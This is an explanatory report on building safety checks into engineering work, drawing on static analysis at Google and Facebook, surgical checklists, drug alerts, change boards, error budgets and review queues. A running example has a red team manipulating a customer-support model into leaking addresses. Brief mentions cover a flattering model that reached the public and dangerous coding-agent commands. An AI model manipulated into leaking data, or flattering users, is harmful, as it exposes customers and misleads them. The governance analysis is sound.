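Google's later system, Tricorder, also comments in code review, but with stricter rules. The team calls a warning an "effective false positive" if the engineer takes no useful action on it, even if the warning is correct. At most 10% of a check's warnings may be effective false positives, a limit the team admits it first chose somewhat arbitrarily.

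Each warning has a "not useful" button, which sends a complaint to the people who maintain the check. A reviewer can click "please fix" instead. If the ratio of "not useful" to "please fix" clicks rises above 10%, the Tricorder team switches the check off until its authors improve it. In early 2018, engineers clicked "please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "not useful" about 250 times.

Complaints can also show that people misunderstand a correct warning. One check flagged a command that accepted only one of the usual codes for inserting text into a message. About once a week, an engineer insisted that the warning was wrong. The team rewrote the warning to say which code the command accepted, and the complaints stopped.

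Tricorder often supplies a fix with its warning, and engineers applied about 3,000 of these fixes a day with a click. For the most reliable checks, Google goes further and stops faulty code from compiling into a program that can run. Engineers had ignored warnings at this stage. Before switching on such a check, the team that wants it fixes every existing example of the fault by sending the code's owners small, ready-made changes to approve. Of the engineers who received one, 57% were happy about it, 41% were neutral and 2% objected. Because that team does most of the work, the new rule uses up little of anyone else's compliance budget.

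Google's managers typically don't require engineers to use these tools, so the clicks are fairly good evidence that engineers find the tools worthwhile. But a check can benefit the public and still annoy engineers. The 10% limit suits common faults with obvious repairs better than rare, serious harms. In the earlier calculation, about half of even the better check's alarms were false, so Google's limit would exclude it from code review, although it caught nine of every ten harmful changes.

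Facebook's Zoncolan tool sends different warnings to different people. It comments directly on a programmer's change only when that type of warning is very reliable. Less certain warnings go to the security engineer on duty, who can dismiss the warning or block the change and help rewrite it. The rest go on the security engineers' list. Facebook can therefore tolerate more false alarms where a missed weakness would be serious, without passing them all on to its programmers.

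### Making the unsafe choice difficult

Infer and Tricorder detect faults already in the code, whereas a safe default prevents them by making the unsafe choice either impossible or much more work than the safe one. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) describes how Google has done this for several of the most common software weaknesses.

Suppose a shop's website looks up an order by inserting whatever the customer types into a database command. If an attacker types part of a command instead of an order number, the database may run it and reveal everyone's orders. This attack is called SQL injection. Programmers are traditionally advised to treat such text carefully every time, but a large program has hundreds of places where they might forget.

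At Google, the usual way to query a database now accepts commands only as a special type of text, which programmers can assemble from trusted sources such as text written in the program itself. They have to pass on what the customer typed separately, so the database treats it as data, not instructions. If a programmer forgets, the code doesn't compile and the error message points to the safe method, so the programmer doesn't have to know what SQL injection is.

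Google used the same approach against cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in another person's browser. According to *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (Kern, 2024), a large application such as Gmail used to have tens of XSS weaknesses a year. By 2025, hundreds of applications built with the safer tools together averaged less than one reported XSS weakness a year. The hundreds of applications that used the safer database tools had gone more than a decade without a reported SQL injection.

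Google did not keep a comparison group of teams without the tools, and it improved other defences in the same years. Wang, Bangert and Kern give two better clues to the cause in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*. In one product, outsiders reported ten XSS weaknesses of one type in the year before its team adopted the tools, two in the year it adopted them and one in the year after. Across the company, a growing share of the remaining weaknesses of this type came from old code that did not yet follow the rule, even as the amount of such code shrank. A general improvement in security would not obviously have helped new code so much more than old code.

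Kern also cites Google's Android operating system, where developers began writing more new code in languages that prevent common memory errors. These errors accounted for 76% of Android's security weaknesses in 2019 and 24% in 2024, even though most of the existing code was still in the older languages. A share can also fall because other weaknesses become more common, but a drop this large suggests that a company can gain a lot by making the safe choice standard for new work, without first rewriting its existing code.

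### The upkeep of a safe default

A safe default still takes work, but specialists do most of it. Google's security engineers have to keep up with new kinds of attack, add to the list of forbidden operations and provide a safe alternative to each. They also take turns answering questions and revise the tools in response to complaints. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* describes a small team that does this for many thousands of web developers.

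When Google introduces a new rule, it automatically exempts existing code so nobody has to stop work to rewrite it. Some teams then clean up their old code. The product whose XSS reports fell from ten to one had a few tens of engineers working on its web pages, and they took about a year to remove most of the violations.

Programmers with a legitimate need for a forbidden operation can ask a security engineer for an exemption. The engineer checks that no safe method would work, reviews the code and adds the file to a central list. Over about four months when the rule was new, the team received fewer than eight requests a week from tens of thousands of engineers at Google. If safe methods had covered less of the ordinary work, the requests would have overwhelmed the reviewers, and programmers would have had more reason to look for a way around the rule. The review makes the unsafe method slower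 to use than the safe one, and Kern says this friction is intentional.

Exemptions need as much attention as the rule. Anthropic's biological filters were also on by default, and a label that switched them off for contractors went unnoticed for 11 months. If one team has to approve every exemption and lists them in one place, it can at least review whether each one still makes sense.

Other companies may find this approach harder to adopt. Wang and colleagues say that it takes the least effort where all the code is in one place, everyone builds it with the same tools, and every change goes through code review. The approach also protects only against mistakes. A determined programmer could copy an attacker's text into the trusted type one letter at a time, though coworkers would probably notice such odd code.

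In the launch example, the company could apply the same idea to its customer records. The support model would request records through a program that returns only those of the logged-in customer, instead of searching the whole database. Even if a stranger manipulated the model, it could not reveal another customer's address from the database, because it would never receive it. An engineer who wanted the model to read more would have to ask for an exemption. The restriction would make the red team's search for leaked addresses much less important, though the team would still have to test the program that controls access. The model could also still give wrong advice about refunds.

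### Prompts inside the tools that AI developers use

Some researchers have tried to build responsible AI work into the software that developers already use to make models. One target is the model card, a standard document that describes what a model is for, how well it works for different groups and what ethical concerns it raises. Model cards are recommended much more often than they are written. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, found only 24 models with explicit model cards on GitHub and 28 from companies, and many of the cards they examined were vague about ethics.

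DocML is a tool for computational notebooks, the documents in which data scientists write code, run it and make notes. It shows the headings of the model card beside the code, explains each one and links to good examples. When the user exports the card, it also points out any sections that are still empty.

Bhat and colleagues gave 16 people two documentation tasks, eight with the DocML tool and eight without. Three people with the tool wrote about ethics, such as noting that the model used people's race, and nobody in the other group did. All 16 had heard about model cards beforehand, so the difference did not come from telling only one group what a card should contain. But if the tool had no effect, chance alone would put all three in that group one time in ten. Because of a technical fault, one of the three also could not use DocML until the end of the second task.

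DocML also did not make people more accurate. Each participant received documentation that contradicted the code in three places. The eight with the tool corrected nine of their 24 contradictions, and the eight without it corrected ten. A heading can remind someone to cover a subject without making them check that what they wrote is true. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory session provides little evidence of how well such prompts work in everyday use.

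*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool for people who build AI applications by writing instructions to a language model. As they write, an alert symbol shows when the application might be risky. Clicking it shows news reports about similar applications that went wrong and AI-written suggestions about who might use the new application and whom it could harm. For a filter that detects toxic messages, for example, the tool suggested that a personnel department might use it to screen job applicants.

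The researchers recruited 42 Google employees, mostly software engineers and product managers, and divided them into three groups of 14. One group used the full tool, another used a simpler version without the interactive map of harms, and the third used a written guide that combined existing advice. Before and after using these, everyone listed the possible harms of a similar application without help.

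| What the group used in between | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|
| Full Farsight | +2.4 |
| Simpler version | +3.0 |
| Written guide | −0.1 |

The simpler version did at least as well as the full one, so a company might not need the full tool. Many participants also shifted from thinking mostly about how the model might fail to thinking more about the people it might affect.

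On average, reviewers who did not know which tool a participant had used rated the harms on the new lists as no more likely or severe than those on the old ones. Longer lists can still be useful, because they may include a harm the team would otherwise have missed. But the sessions lasted at most 90 minutes, and nobody checked whether participants later changed a product. The effect could also wear off, as with the vivid stories of harm.

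In 2026, AI teams still have little evidence comparable to Facebook's and Google's records of what programmers fixed. Deng and colleagues call for researchers to study responsible AI tools over long periods inside real organisations. Some of the most detailed recent figures from everyday AI work are for Anthropic's auto mode, which requires very little effort from developers.

### Adding questions to an existing review

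A company can also add a new check to a procedure that people already follow. For instance, it could add questions about fairness to the privacy review that many product teams have to pass. In the launch example, the privacy reviewer already asks which customer records the model reads. The same meeting could cover whether the model correctly interprets messages from customers who write in poor English, and whether it offers them refunds as readily as it does others.

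A joint privacy and ethics review has some of the advantages that code review had for Infer. The team already has the facts, the review has a place in the schedule, and a particular person expects an answer. Privacy law may give the reviewer more influence than a separate ethics specialist. People who skip questions about fairness may still answer questions about data sources, as one data scientist did in Nahar and colleagues' study. A joint review could therefore ask which groups of customers are missing from the data.

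Infer's warnings were specific and often easy to act on, while a question such as "Is the product fair?" is neither. Ten more questions take the same time on any form, so the company saves effort only if it removes duplicates. A privacy specialist may not know what a good answer about fairness looks like. Reading about the data may not be enough either, because finding out whether a model treats people differently usually requires testing it. If the review happens in the last week, the added questions will come as late as the old ones.

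A company could find out by adding the questions to some teams' existing work and giving other teams a separate form. It should then count the problems each group finds and fixes, rather than the answers it completes.

### What a program can check and what needs judgement

A program can check a rule reliably if the company can state exactly what counts as a violation and the program can observe it. Few harms are entirely of this kind, as the launch example illustrates:

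| Possible problem | What a program can do | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads another customer's record | Refuse the request | Who should have access to what |
| The team releases a version that nobody has tested | Compare the version number with the test record | Whether the test was thorough enough |
| The model gives wrong advice about refunds | Compare its answers with a list of correct ones | Which questions belong on the list, and which errors are serious |
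| The model treats some customers worse than others | Measure differences between groups | Which groups to compare, and what difference is unfair |
| Customers use the model in a way nobody expected | Flag unusual conversations | Whether the new use is harmful |

*Farsight* shows how hard it can be to judge the likelihood and severity of harms. Its seven reviewers all had experience with responsible AI, and three of them rated each harm. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If specialists disagree this much, a program that gives each harm a severity score will hide the disagreement without resolving it. The reviewers were AI researchers, and people who know the product or might suffer the harm could have agreed more, or at least disagreed for better reasons.

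People are also poor at repetitive review. Google's book on secure and reliable systems warns that expert reviewers tend to be drawn to new kinds of attack and interesting design flaws, and may find it less exciting to check hundreds of page templates for the same familiar mistake. Automating the checks for familiar mistakes leaves reviewers more time for the problems that only they can recognise.

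The division between the two can shift. When a security engineer at Facebook discovers a new kind of weakness, the Zoncolan team considers whether the tool could detect it, tries out a rule on existing code and refines it with the engineer's help. If the rule is reliable enough, Zoncolan applies it to every new change. The company in the launch example could do the same with the red team's tricks. Once a tester gets the model to reveal an address, a program can repeat that trick on every later version within minutes. An engineer who fixes the leak on day 13 could then check that afternoon whether the trick still works, though only the red team could look for new ones.

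## When do mandatory gates and checklists hold?

An automated test can repeat a known attack on every new version, but a person still has to judge whether the red team looked hard enough and whether its findings should stop the launch. Companies usually turn these judgements into mandatory gates. Some of the best evidence on how people treat mandatory checks comes from surgery, where hospitals around the world adopted the same short checklist and researchers tracked patient outcomes.

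### One checklist, three results

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic ("sign-in"), before the first cut ("time-out") and before the patient leaves the operating room ("sign-out"). Most items are simple checks, such as the patient's identity or known allergies. At the time-out, everyone also gives their name and role, and the surgeon says what might go wrong.

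In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, adopted the checklist. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

The researchers also recorded whether teams took six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics within the hour before the first cut. Teams took all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist and 56.7% afterwards. Even with the checklist and a full-time data collector in each hospital, teams missed at least one step for more than four in ten patients.

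The six steps can't explain the whole improvement. One hospital was already taking all six for 94.1% of its patients, and that rate hardly changed, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. It had held no formal team briefings before the study, so the new briefings may have helped, but the researchers couldn't measure how often teams held them. Staff may also have been more careful because they knew about the study. Three hospitals also began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the wards, where delays were common. A hospital that printed the list without making this change would not get the benefit of it.

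In 2010, Ontario put public pressure on its hospitals to adopt surgical safety checklists by requiring them to publish how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and both changes could easily be chance. The results are consistent with a drop in deaths of up to about 20%, but not with anything close to the halving in the eight hospitals.

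Neither study had a control group. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) came closer to one with a stepped-wedge trial, in which every group eventually receives the new measure, in random order. Five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals started using the checklist a few weeks apart. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%. Patients went home almost a day earlier on average, and the operations took no longer.

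The 11.5% complication rate covers only operations in which the team used all three parts of the checklist. The rate for all operations after the checklist was introduced was 12.4%, which implies a rate of about 15% when teams used only part of the checklist or none of it. Teams may have skipped parts in difficult emergencies, so this doesn't prove that completing the checklist protected patients. The 15% is also noticeably lower than the original 19.9%, which suggests that something besides the checklist had changed. One possible explanation is the mix of patients. Orthopaedic operations, which had far fewer complications than heart and chest surgery, rose from 33% to 55% of the total. The effect remained after Haugen and colleagues adjusted for this, but *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, still criticises the trial for comparing unlike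 groups and for leaving out operations in which teams did not complete the checklist.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Before and after | Before and after | Random order of introduction |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% | 19.9% → 12.4% (all operations) |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% (could be chance) | 1.6% → 1.0% (could be chance) |
| Use of the checklist | All six measured steps for 56.7% of patients | Nearly complete, by the hospitals' own reports | All three parts in 73.4% of operations |

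The two studies that found a clear benefit reported the lowest checklist use, probably because they measured it more strictly than Ontario, where hospitals reported their own use. The eight hospitals each had to have a local researcher leading the project and management support, and the Norwegian specialties had a training programme. Ontario's patients were also less likely to die before the checklist was introduced, which left less room for improvement. In the richer four of the eight hospitals, the fall in deaths from 0.9% to 0.6% could also have been due to chance.

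A national checklist programme can still go well. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 review, includes a study of Scotland, where deaths after surgery fell by a relative 36.6% with the introduction of the checklist. Patients who had no surgery showed no similar trend. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme, so the checklist may account for only part of the fall.

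### The form and the conversation

A hospital can report nearly complete use of the surgical safety checklist even when its teams often skip the conversation the checklist calls for, because filling in the form is separate from having the conversation. In *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, researchers observed 51 operations at a large Canadian teaching hospital and found that the hospital based its reports on a compliance form, not on the checklist itself. The law required this documentation, so someone outside the operating room read the form, but only the people in the room knew whether the conversation had taken place.

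Measured compliance with a checklist depends on what is counted. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* examined a compulsory form in gynaecological surgery. The form was in the patient's file in 93% of cases, but staff had ticked every item in only 22%. Staff also filed it less often at night. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* reports that hospitals described the checklist as standard practice, but a statewide survey found that they used it inconsistently.

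Surgical teams tend to skip the end of the checklist. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 26 studies, found that teams started the list in more than 90% of operations but completed the sign-out in fewer than half. *Compliance of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist at a Pediatric Surgical Unit* cites a New Zealand study in which teams held the sign-in in 99 of 100 operations and the sign-out in two. The study of gynaecological surgery suggests a reason. The time-out has an obvious place just before the first cut, but the sign-out is due "before the surgeons leave", which is not a particular moment in the patient's treatment. By then the operation is over, and the surgeon may be needed elsewhere. One exception is the paediatric unit, which completed more sign-outs than time-outs.

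AI companies have their own sign-outs, such as a review of complaints two weeks after a launch. By then the product works, the team has moved on, and skipping the review delays nothing. The company in the launch example could release the new model to a tenth of its customers first and require the review before releasing it to the rest, which the team wants to do.

Unclear duties also weaken a checklist. ECRI (2014), a patient-safety organisation, describes a children's hospital that expected surgeons to run the checklist but had never specified their role. The hospital adapted the list with its staff, clarified who should do what, held workshops and gave out report cards. Adherence rose from 30% to 96% of operations over two years. *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist* (2014) reports that trained observers watched the teams, so the figures don't depend on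 the teams' own forms. But the hospital made so many changes at once that nobody can tell which of them mattered.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center made its time-out harder to skip. Large screens in the operating rooms show 13 questions, and staff can't continue documenting the operation until they have ticked all of them. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* reports compliance of essentially 100%. The software ensures that staff tick every box, but not that anyone looks at the patient's wristband first. Similarly, the testers who approved dangerous commands from a coding agent had answered every approval request.

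### A drug alert that doctors could hardly avoid

Doctors override many alerts, so a hospital might want to make the most important ones unavoidable. Brian Strom and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial that began in August 2006 at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia. They chose two drugs that can cause serious bleeding when taken together: warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and a common antibiotic.

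The trial divided 1,981 clinicians into two groups. In the first group, the computer blocked any attempt to order both drugs for a patient. A clinician could get past the block only by certifying that the patient needed the combination, which the researchers had deliberately made inconvenient. The second group received the usual call from a pharmacist. The researchers counted a success if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes.

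| | Alerts | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-total block | 194 | 111 | 57.2% |
| Pharmacist's call | 148 | 20 | 13.5% |

The block worked about four times as well by this measure, but the hospitals' ethics board stopped the trial after six months. Four patients in the first group had gone without one of the drugs when they needed it. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. Penn Medicine, the health system that ran the trial, says that nobody was harmed and that about 300 of its patients a year receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some people who have HIV.

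The trial counted a success whenever a doctor gave up on ordering both drugs, even if the doctor was right to want both. Judged by blocked orders alone, the trial would have looked very successful. The researchers noticed the delays only because they were also following the patients. Any company that judges a hard gate by how much it blocks could make the same mistake.

The ethics board had originally rejected the study because it thought the block would so obviously work that denying it to half of the clinicians would be unethical. Strom concluded that such systems can have side effects, so hospitals should test them as they test treatments. He told HCPLive, in *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good*, that hospitals should reserve hard alerts for cases with no acceptable alternative, such as prescribing a pregnant woman an acne drug that causes birth defects.

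### What a hard block needs

Suppose the company in the launch example requires every version of its model to undergo the five-day red-team test before going live. A week after a launch, support staff find the model giving out customers' addresses. An engineer fixes the fault in an hour, but under the rule the leaking version stays online for five more days while the fixed one is tested.

The company should let anyone on the team make the system safer without permission, by switching the model off or going back to the previous version. If the company can't do without the model, the engineer needs a reviewer on call who can approve the repair quickly. That reviewer shouldn't be the director who promised the client a delivery date. The Philadelphia block left the doctor struggling with a computer, but a reviewer could ask what changed and decide within the hour.

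The approval should cover only the repaired version and expire after, say, a week. The red team must test that version before then. Without an end date, an emergency permission can become the normal way to release. An end date might also have prompted someone to recheck the setting that switched off Anthropic's biological filters for 11 months.

An override should take some effort, or people will use it whenever they are in a hurry. That effort should go into explaining why the case needs an override, because an awkward screen burdens doctors who have a good reason as much as those who don't. Vanderbilt cuts its 13 questions to three in emergencies, so people still use the check when they don't have time for all 13.

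A company can also use the record of overrides to judge how well the gate works. If reviewers grant nearly every request, the gate probably stops too much harmless work. If there are no requests, the gate may be accurate, or the engineers may have found another way to release. To find out which, the company would have to compare the versions customers are using with the versions that passed the test.

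### Boards that approve almost everything

Many companies send software changes to a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists from outside the team that wrote the code. *Streamlining change approval* reports findings from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys people who build and run software. Companies that required outside approval released changes more slowly, and DORA found no evidence that fewer of their changes failed.

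DORA's explanation is that teams respond to a slow process by saving up changes and releasing them together. If a release with 30 changes breaks something, any of them could be the cause. The survey data supported this link between heavy approval, larger releases and more failures. DORA also warns of a vicious circle in which a company reacts to each failure by adding another approval, which makes the next failure more likely. Adams and Sasse had described much the same circle for passwords.

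These are correlations from a survey, so the boards may not have caused the failures. A bank with old, fragile software, for example, has good reason to be slow and cautious, and it may have set up its board after a bad failure. The fragile software would then explain both the board and the failures. Forrester's *The New Change Management*, based on a consultancy's research, reports that companies that managed changes well had more reliable systems, but that sending every change to a board had no relationship with reliability.

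Britain's financial regulator reviewed records of about a million changes to firms' systems, according to High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023). Boards approved more than 90% of major changes, and at some firms they rejected none in 2019. A board that rejects nothing may be useless, or fear of rejection may make teams prepare well. But the regulator also found that frequent releases were associated with success, as Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that long preparation for a board is what keeps systems running.

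DORA recommends that a colleague review each change while the work is in progress, with automatic tests to catch faults early. This can still satisfy rules that forbid people from approving their own changes. The board would keep the decisions that require seniority, such as whether to accept a business risk to launch sooner. DORA also found that teams did better when they knew exactly what they had to do to get an approval, a low-effort improvement that helped even when the company kept its formal process.

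People usually notice the kind of software failures DORA studies quickly, and the team can undo the change. Some AI harms are harder to notice or undo. If a shop's website goes down, customers complain within minutes, but a model that gives slightly worse refunds to people who write in poor English may do so for a year without anyone noticing. A company also can't take back a model that others have already downloaded. A quick review by a colleague therefore suits a change to the website much better than the release of a downloadable model. The colleague may also want the launch as badly as the author does, so for serious harms the reviewer should come from another team.

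### How Google kept its launch checklist short

At one time, Google launched up to 70 products and features a week, and a small team of launch coordination engineers checked them. *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large online services running), describes the team's checklist, in which each question leads to a task. For example, if users could abuse the new service, the developers must limit how many requests each user can make, and the checklist names a shared tool for doing so.

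Google knew that a burdensome list would fail. The chapter warns that engineers tend to sidestep a process they find too heavy or not useful enough, especially when they are rushing to launch. But there is always another sensible question to ask, and the person who adds it doesn't have to answer it 70 times a week. At one point, Google required a vice president's approval for each new question, which made extra work for the people who wanted to lengthen the list.

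It later replaced this with two rules. Someone has to show that each question matters, ideally by pointing to a launch that went wrong, and every instruction has to be concrete enough for a developer to carry out. Once or twice a year, a team member checks the whole list for obsolete questions.

Google reduced the checklist's burden most by changing the work behind the questions. Once it had a standard tool for limiting requests, a single line telling developers to use that tool replaced long sections of the checklist. The team also created a simpler process for common types of launch, such as opening an existing product in another country, and worked with the owners of tedious approvals to automate them in ordinary cases. *Reliable Launches at Scale* (Kirsch, 2017) reports that the team eventually turned the list into a self-service tool.

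The company in the launch example could shorten its 40-question questionnaire in the same way. If a program fetches only the logged-in customer's records, the company could replace the questions about access to other customers' data with one asking whether the model uses that program. The product manager could answer truthfully in a few seconds, and the release software could check the answer.

A rule that favours questions prompted by past disasters can miss new kinds of failure, which is a clear weakness for AI. OpenAI's launch process had no test for flattery until a flattering model had reached the public. Google's chapter describes a partial solution, which is to treat unfamiliar products differently. Before the first Android phones launched, the launch team brought in mobile specialists and worked out which questions still applied, because it could not fix phones already sold as quickly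 as it could fix Gmail.

Google's account comes from the people who ran the process, and it has no figures on how many failures the list prevented or how often engineers avoided it. The company has since published a completely rewritten edition of *Site Reliability Engineering*, so its current practice may differ.

The chapter also describes a launch date that nobody could move. Google hosted a website on which children could follow Santa Claus around the world on Christmas Eve. On that day in 2011, its satellite-image service received 25 times its normal peak traffic. The engineers had built "Make-children-cry switches", which could turn off parts of the site to protect the rest. Such switches let a team that finds a fault late launch on time without the faulty part. In the launch example, the director could release the model on day 15 with its access to addresses turned off, and turn that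 access on when the repair has passed the test.

### Agreeing on the consequence before the failure

Most gates don't specify what happens after a bad result, so the team and the reviewer have to argue about it days before a launch, when the team has the most to lose. Google's reliability engineers settle this earlier with an error budget, which another chapter of the same book explains. The managers of a service first decide how reliable it has to be. If it has to work 99.9% of the time, the budget is the remaining 0.1%, or about 43 minutes of failure in 30 days.

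While any budget remains, the developers can release new features as fast as they like. When failures have used it up, they stop releasing and work on reliability until the service is back within its target. A monitoring system tracks the budget, so nobody has to decide whether the last failure was serious enough to stop releases. The budget also gives developers a reason to test carefully, because a careless release uses up minutes they will want later.

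An error budget could have stopped the drift in the earlier example, where successful attacks on the support model rose from two in 1,000 to three, five and then eight. If the company had agreed in spring to block any release with more than three, it would have blocked the one with five. The reviewer would have compared the result with the original limit instead of last month's figure.

The method suits harms that are frequent enough to count and mild enough to tolerate in small numbers. A monthly budget would make no sense for helping someone make a biological weapon. The method also needs a fixed target. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks already name consequences in advance, and disputes about them are over what the words mean and who may change them. A limit in minutes is less open to dispute than "significantly help", but a director who can raise it from three to eight can still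 get past the gate.

### The queue in front of one reviewer

A gate can delay a launch badly even when the review itself is short. Suppose one specialist reviews every product at a company, and a review takes two days on average. Requests arrive at random times, and the length of the reviews follows an exponential distribution, which means that most are fairly short and a few are very long. If the specialist is busy for a fraction b of the time, queueing theory gives the average wait before a review begins:

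wait = b ÷ (1 − b) × 2 days

| Share of time busy | Reviews in 100 working days | Average wait | Wait plus review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 2 days | 4 days |
| 80% | 40 | 8 days | 10 days |
| 90% | 45 | 18 days | 20 days |
| 95% | 47.5 | 38 days | 40 days |

When a specialist goes from 80% to 95% booked, they do less than a fifth more work, but the wait becomes almost five times as long because the queue shrinks only when they have time to spare. If three requests arrive on the same morning, a specialist with one free day in five can catch up within a few weeks, but one with a free day in 20 is likely to receive another batch before finishing the first.

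The product teams see a 40-day approval as bureaucracy or indifference, although the specialist works almost without a break. Asking the specialist to hurry would shorten the wait, but probably by making the reviews shallower. A second reviewer who takes requests from the same queue would cut the average wait from 38 days to about 14 hours. Each reviewer would then be busy less than half the time. That spare time keeps the queue short, though a finance department may see it as waste.

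Actual waits may be somewhat shorter or longer than the formula's results. If every review took exactly two days, waits would be half as long, which is a good reason to cap the length of a single review. But launches tend to cluster before conferences and the end of a quarter, which makes the queue longer than random arrivals would. The figures are also long-run averages. At 95%, a new reviewer may take many months to fall that far behind, so a company that tests a gate for six weeks could easily conclude that it causes no delay.

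The same arithmetic applies to the red team in the launch example. If it tests products from several departments, spends exactly five days on each and is busy 80% of the time, a team that arrives without a booking waits ten days on average before its test begins. The 15-day schedule doesn't allow for that wait. A team with a repaired model would have to queue again unless the red team reserved time for repeat tests.

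### Matching the review to the risk

Companies can also shorten the queue by reviewing fewer changes. DORA counts treating all changes alike as a common mistake, because reviewers then spend attention on changes that don't need it. Suppose the specialist who is busy 95% of the time stops reviewing the safest fifth of the requests and leaves them to automatic tests. If the other reviews still take two days on average, the specialist is busy 76% of the time, and the wait falls from 38 days to just over six. The real gain would probably be smaller, since the safest requests tend to be the quickest to review.

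In the launch example, a new greeting might need only automatic tests, and a change to the refund rules might need an hour with a reviewer from another team. A version that can read a new kind of customer record would go to the red team. Its members would then have time to examine that version properly, which they don't have if they also read 40 answers about the greeting.

However, risk tiers like these create an incentive to understate risk. A team that honestly describes its release as risky may wait for weeks, while one that calls it a "minor update" can launch the same afternoon. The person who fills in the form usually knows which answer leads to which queue. Words such as "minor" and "sensitive" are vague enough that they can give an optimistic answer without lying, particularly under time pressure.

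Spot checks help less than a company might expect. Suppose an honest answer delays a team by ten days, as it would with a specialist who is busy 80% of the time, and the company sends one in ten supposedly minor releases to a full review anyway. A team that understates its risk then loses one day on average, so the company would have to penalize teams it catches by the equivalent of more than 90 further days of delay to make honesty the better choice. With a second reviewer, an honest answer delays the team by only about two and a half days, and a penalty of about 21 days would be enough. Most engineers don't calculate like this, and many would answer honestly even if it delayed them, but honesty is easier when the queue is short.

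Basing the tier on facts that a program can read is safer than basing it on the team's opinion of its own work. The release software can check whether the new version has access to another database, can send messages or issue refunds, or comes from a newly trained model. Someone from outside the team can settle the remaining cases. That person needs to be able to move a release up a tier without proving that it is dangerous, because the purpose of the review is to find that out. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex was also about a tier, and OpenAI set the tier for a model it was selling.

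## What keeps people following a process after the first year?

Most trials of safety checks follow people for weeks or months, which is too short to show whether a check becomes routine. Poller, Kocksch and colleagues (2017), in *Can security become a routine?*, studied a software development group during and after a visit from security consultants. The consultants tested the group's product, reported its weaknesses and trained the developers. The developers came to understand security better but did not change how they worked.

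The developers dealt with the weaknesses in the consultants' report during stabilisation, when they fixed faults to make the product more reliable. The weaknesses suited this routine because each was a specific fault that someone could repair and cross off. The developers went on building new features as before. Security remained intangible in that work, probably because a customer can see whether a feature works but nobody can see the absence of a weakness. The developers acknowledged that something still needed to change, yet they defended the structure that prevented it. They may have had good reason to do so if that structure helped them deliver features on time.

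In the launch example, the engineers might fix every leak the red team reports and still plan the next feature without asking who could misuse it. If that feature lets the model read delivery notes, some of which contain door codes, the red team will find a new leak in the next release.

*Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?* (Türpe, Kocksch and Poller, 2016), by three of the same researchers, describes a one-year study of a major software vendor, probably the same fieldwork. They concluded that a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a product, raises developers' awareness. But they found that lasting change is difficult unless security has a place in how the organisation communicates and works together, for example through a dedicated stakeholder. They did not compare the team with one that had such a stakeholder, so this remedy is a reasonable inference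 but untested.

### Champions and rewards

That person could be a security champion. In *Secure Software Engineering in the Financial Services* (2021), three practitioners describe training one or more senior programmers in a team for this role. The security specialists then have a direct contact in the team, and the other developers can focus on features.

That last advantage is also a risk. If the other developers leave security entirely to the champion, it may disappear from the team's work when the champion changes jobs. A champion who can only answer questions may also have no more influence over new features than the consultants had. The practitioners explain why the arrangement appeals to them but give no figures on whether champions' teams write safer code or keep up their checks longer. One of the three trains the champions and so has a reason to think well of them.

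*Security Incentivization* (Rass, Pinzger and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards in an experiment, though its results are weak. Over a semester, 84 students at an Austrian university built multiplayer games in 14 teams. Each team wrote an Android app and the server program that connected the players. Eight teams could earn bonus points for reducing the security issues that automatic scanners found in their code. The other six could earn the same number of points for general code quality. All the teams received reports on both security and code quality, so only the reward differed.

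The bonus was worth up to 20 points on top of a possible 200, enough to raise a student's final mark by a full grade. Each member of a team received the same bonus. The researchers measured issues per line of code at the end of each of three stages and offered up to ten points in each of the last two. A team that halved its issues per line during one of those stages earned five points.

Over the whole course, the median was 0.05 issues per line for the teams with the security bonus and 0.08 for the others. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. But the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the stage and for whether the code belonged to the app or the server. The averages below, calculated from the coefficients of their statistical model, suggest why.

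| Average number of issues | Stage 1 (no bonus) | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server, security bonus | 18 | 44 | 53 |
| Server, quality bonus | 56 | 142 | 198 |
| App, security bonus | 86 | 226 | 503 |
| App, quality bonus | 157 | 282 | 365 |

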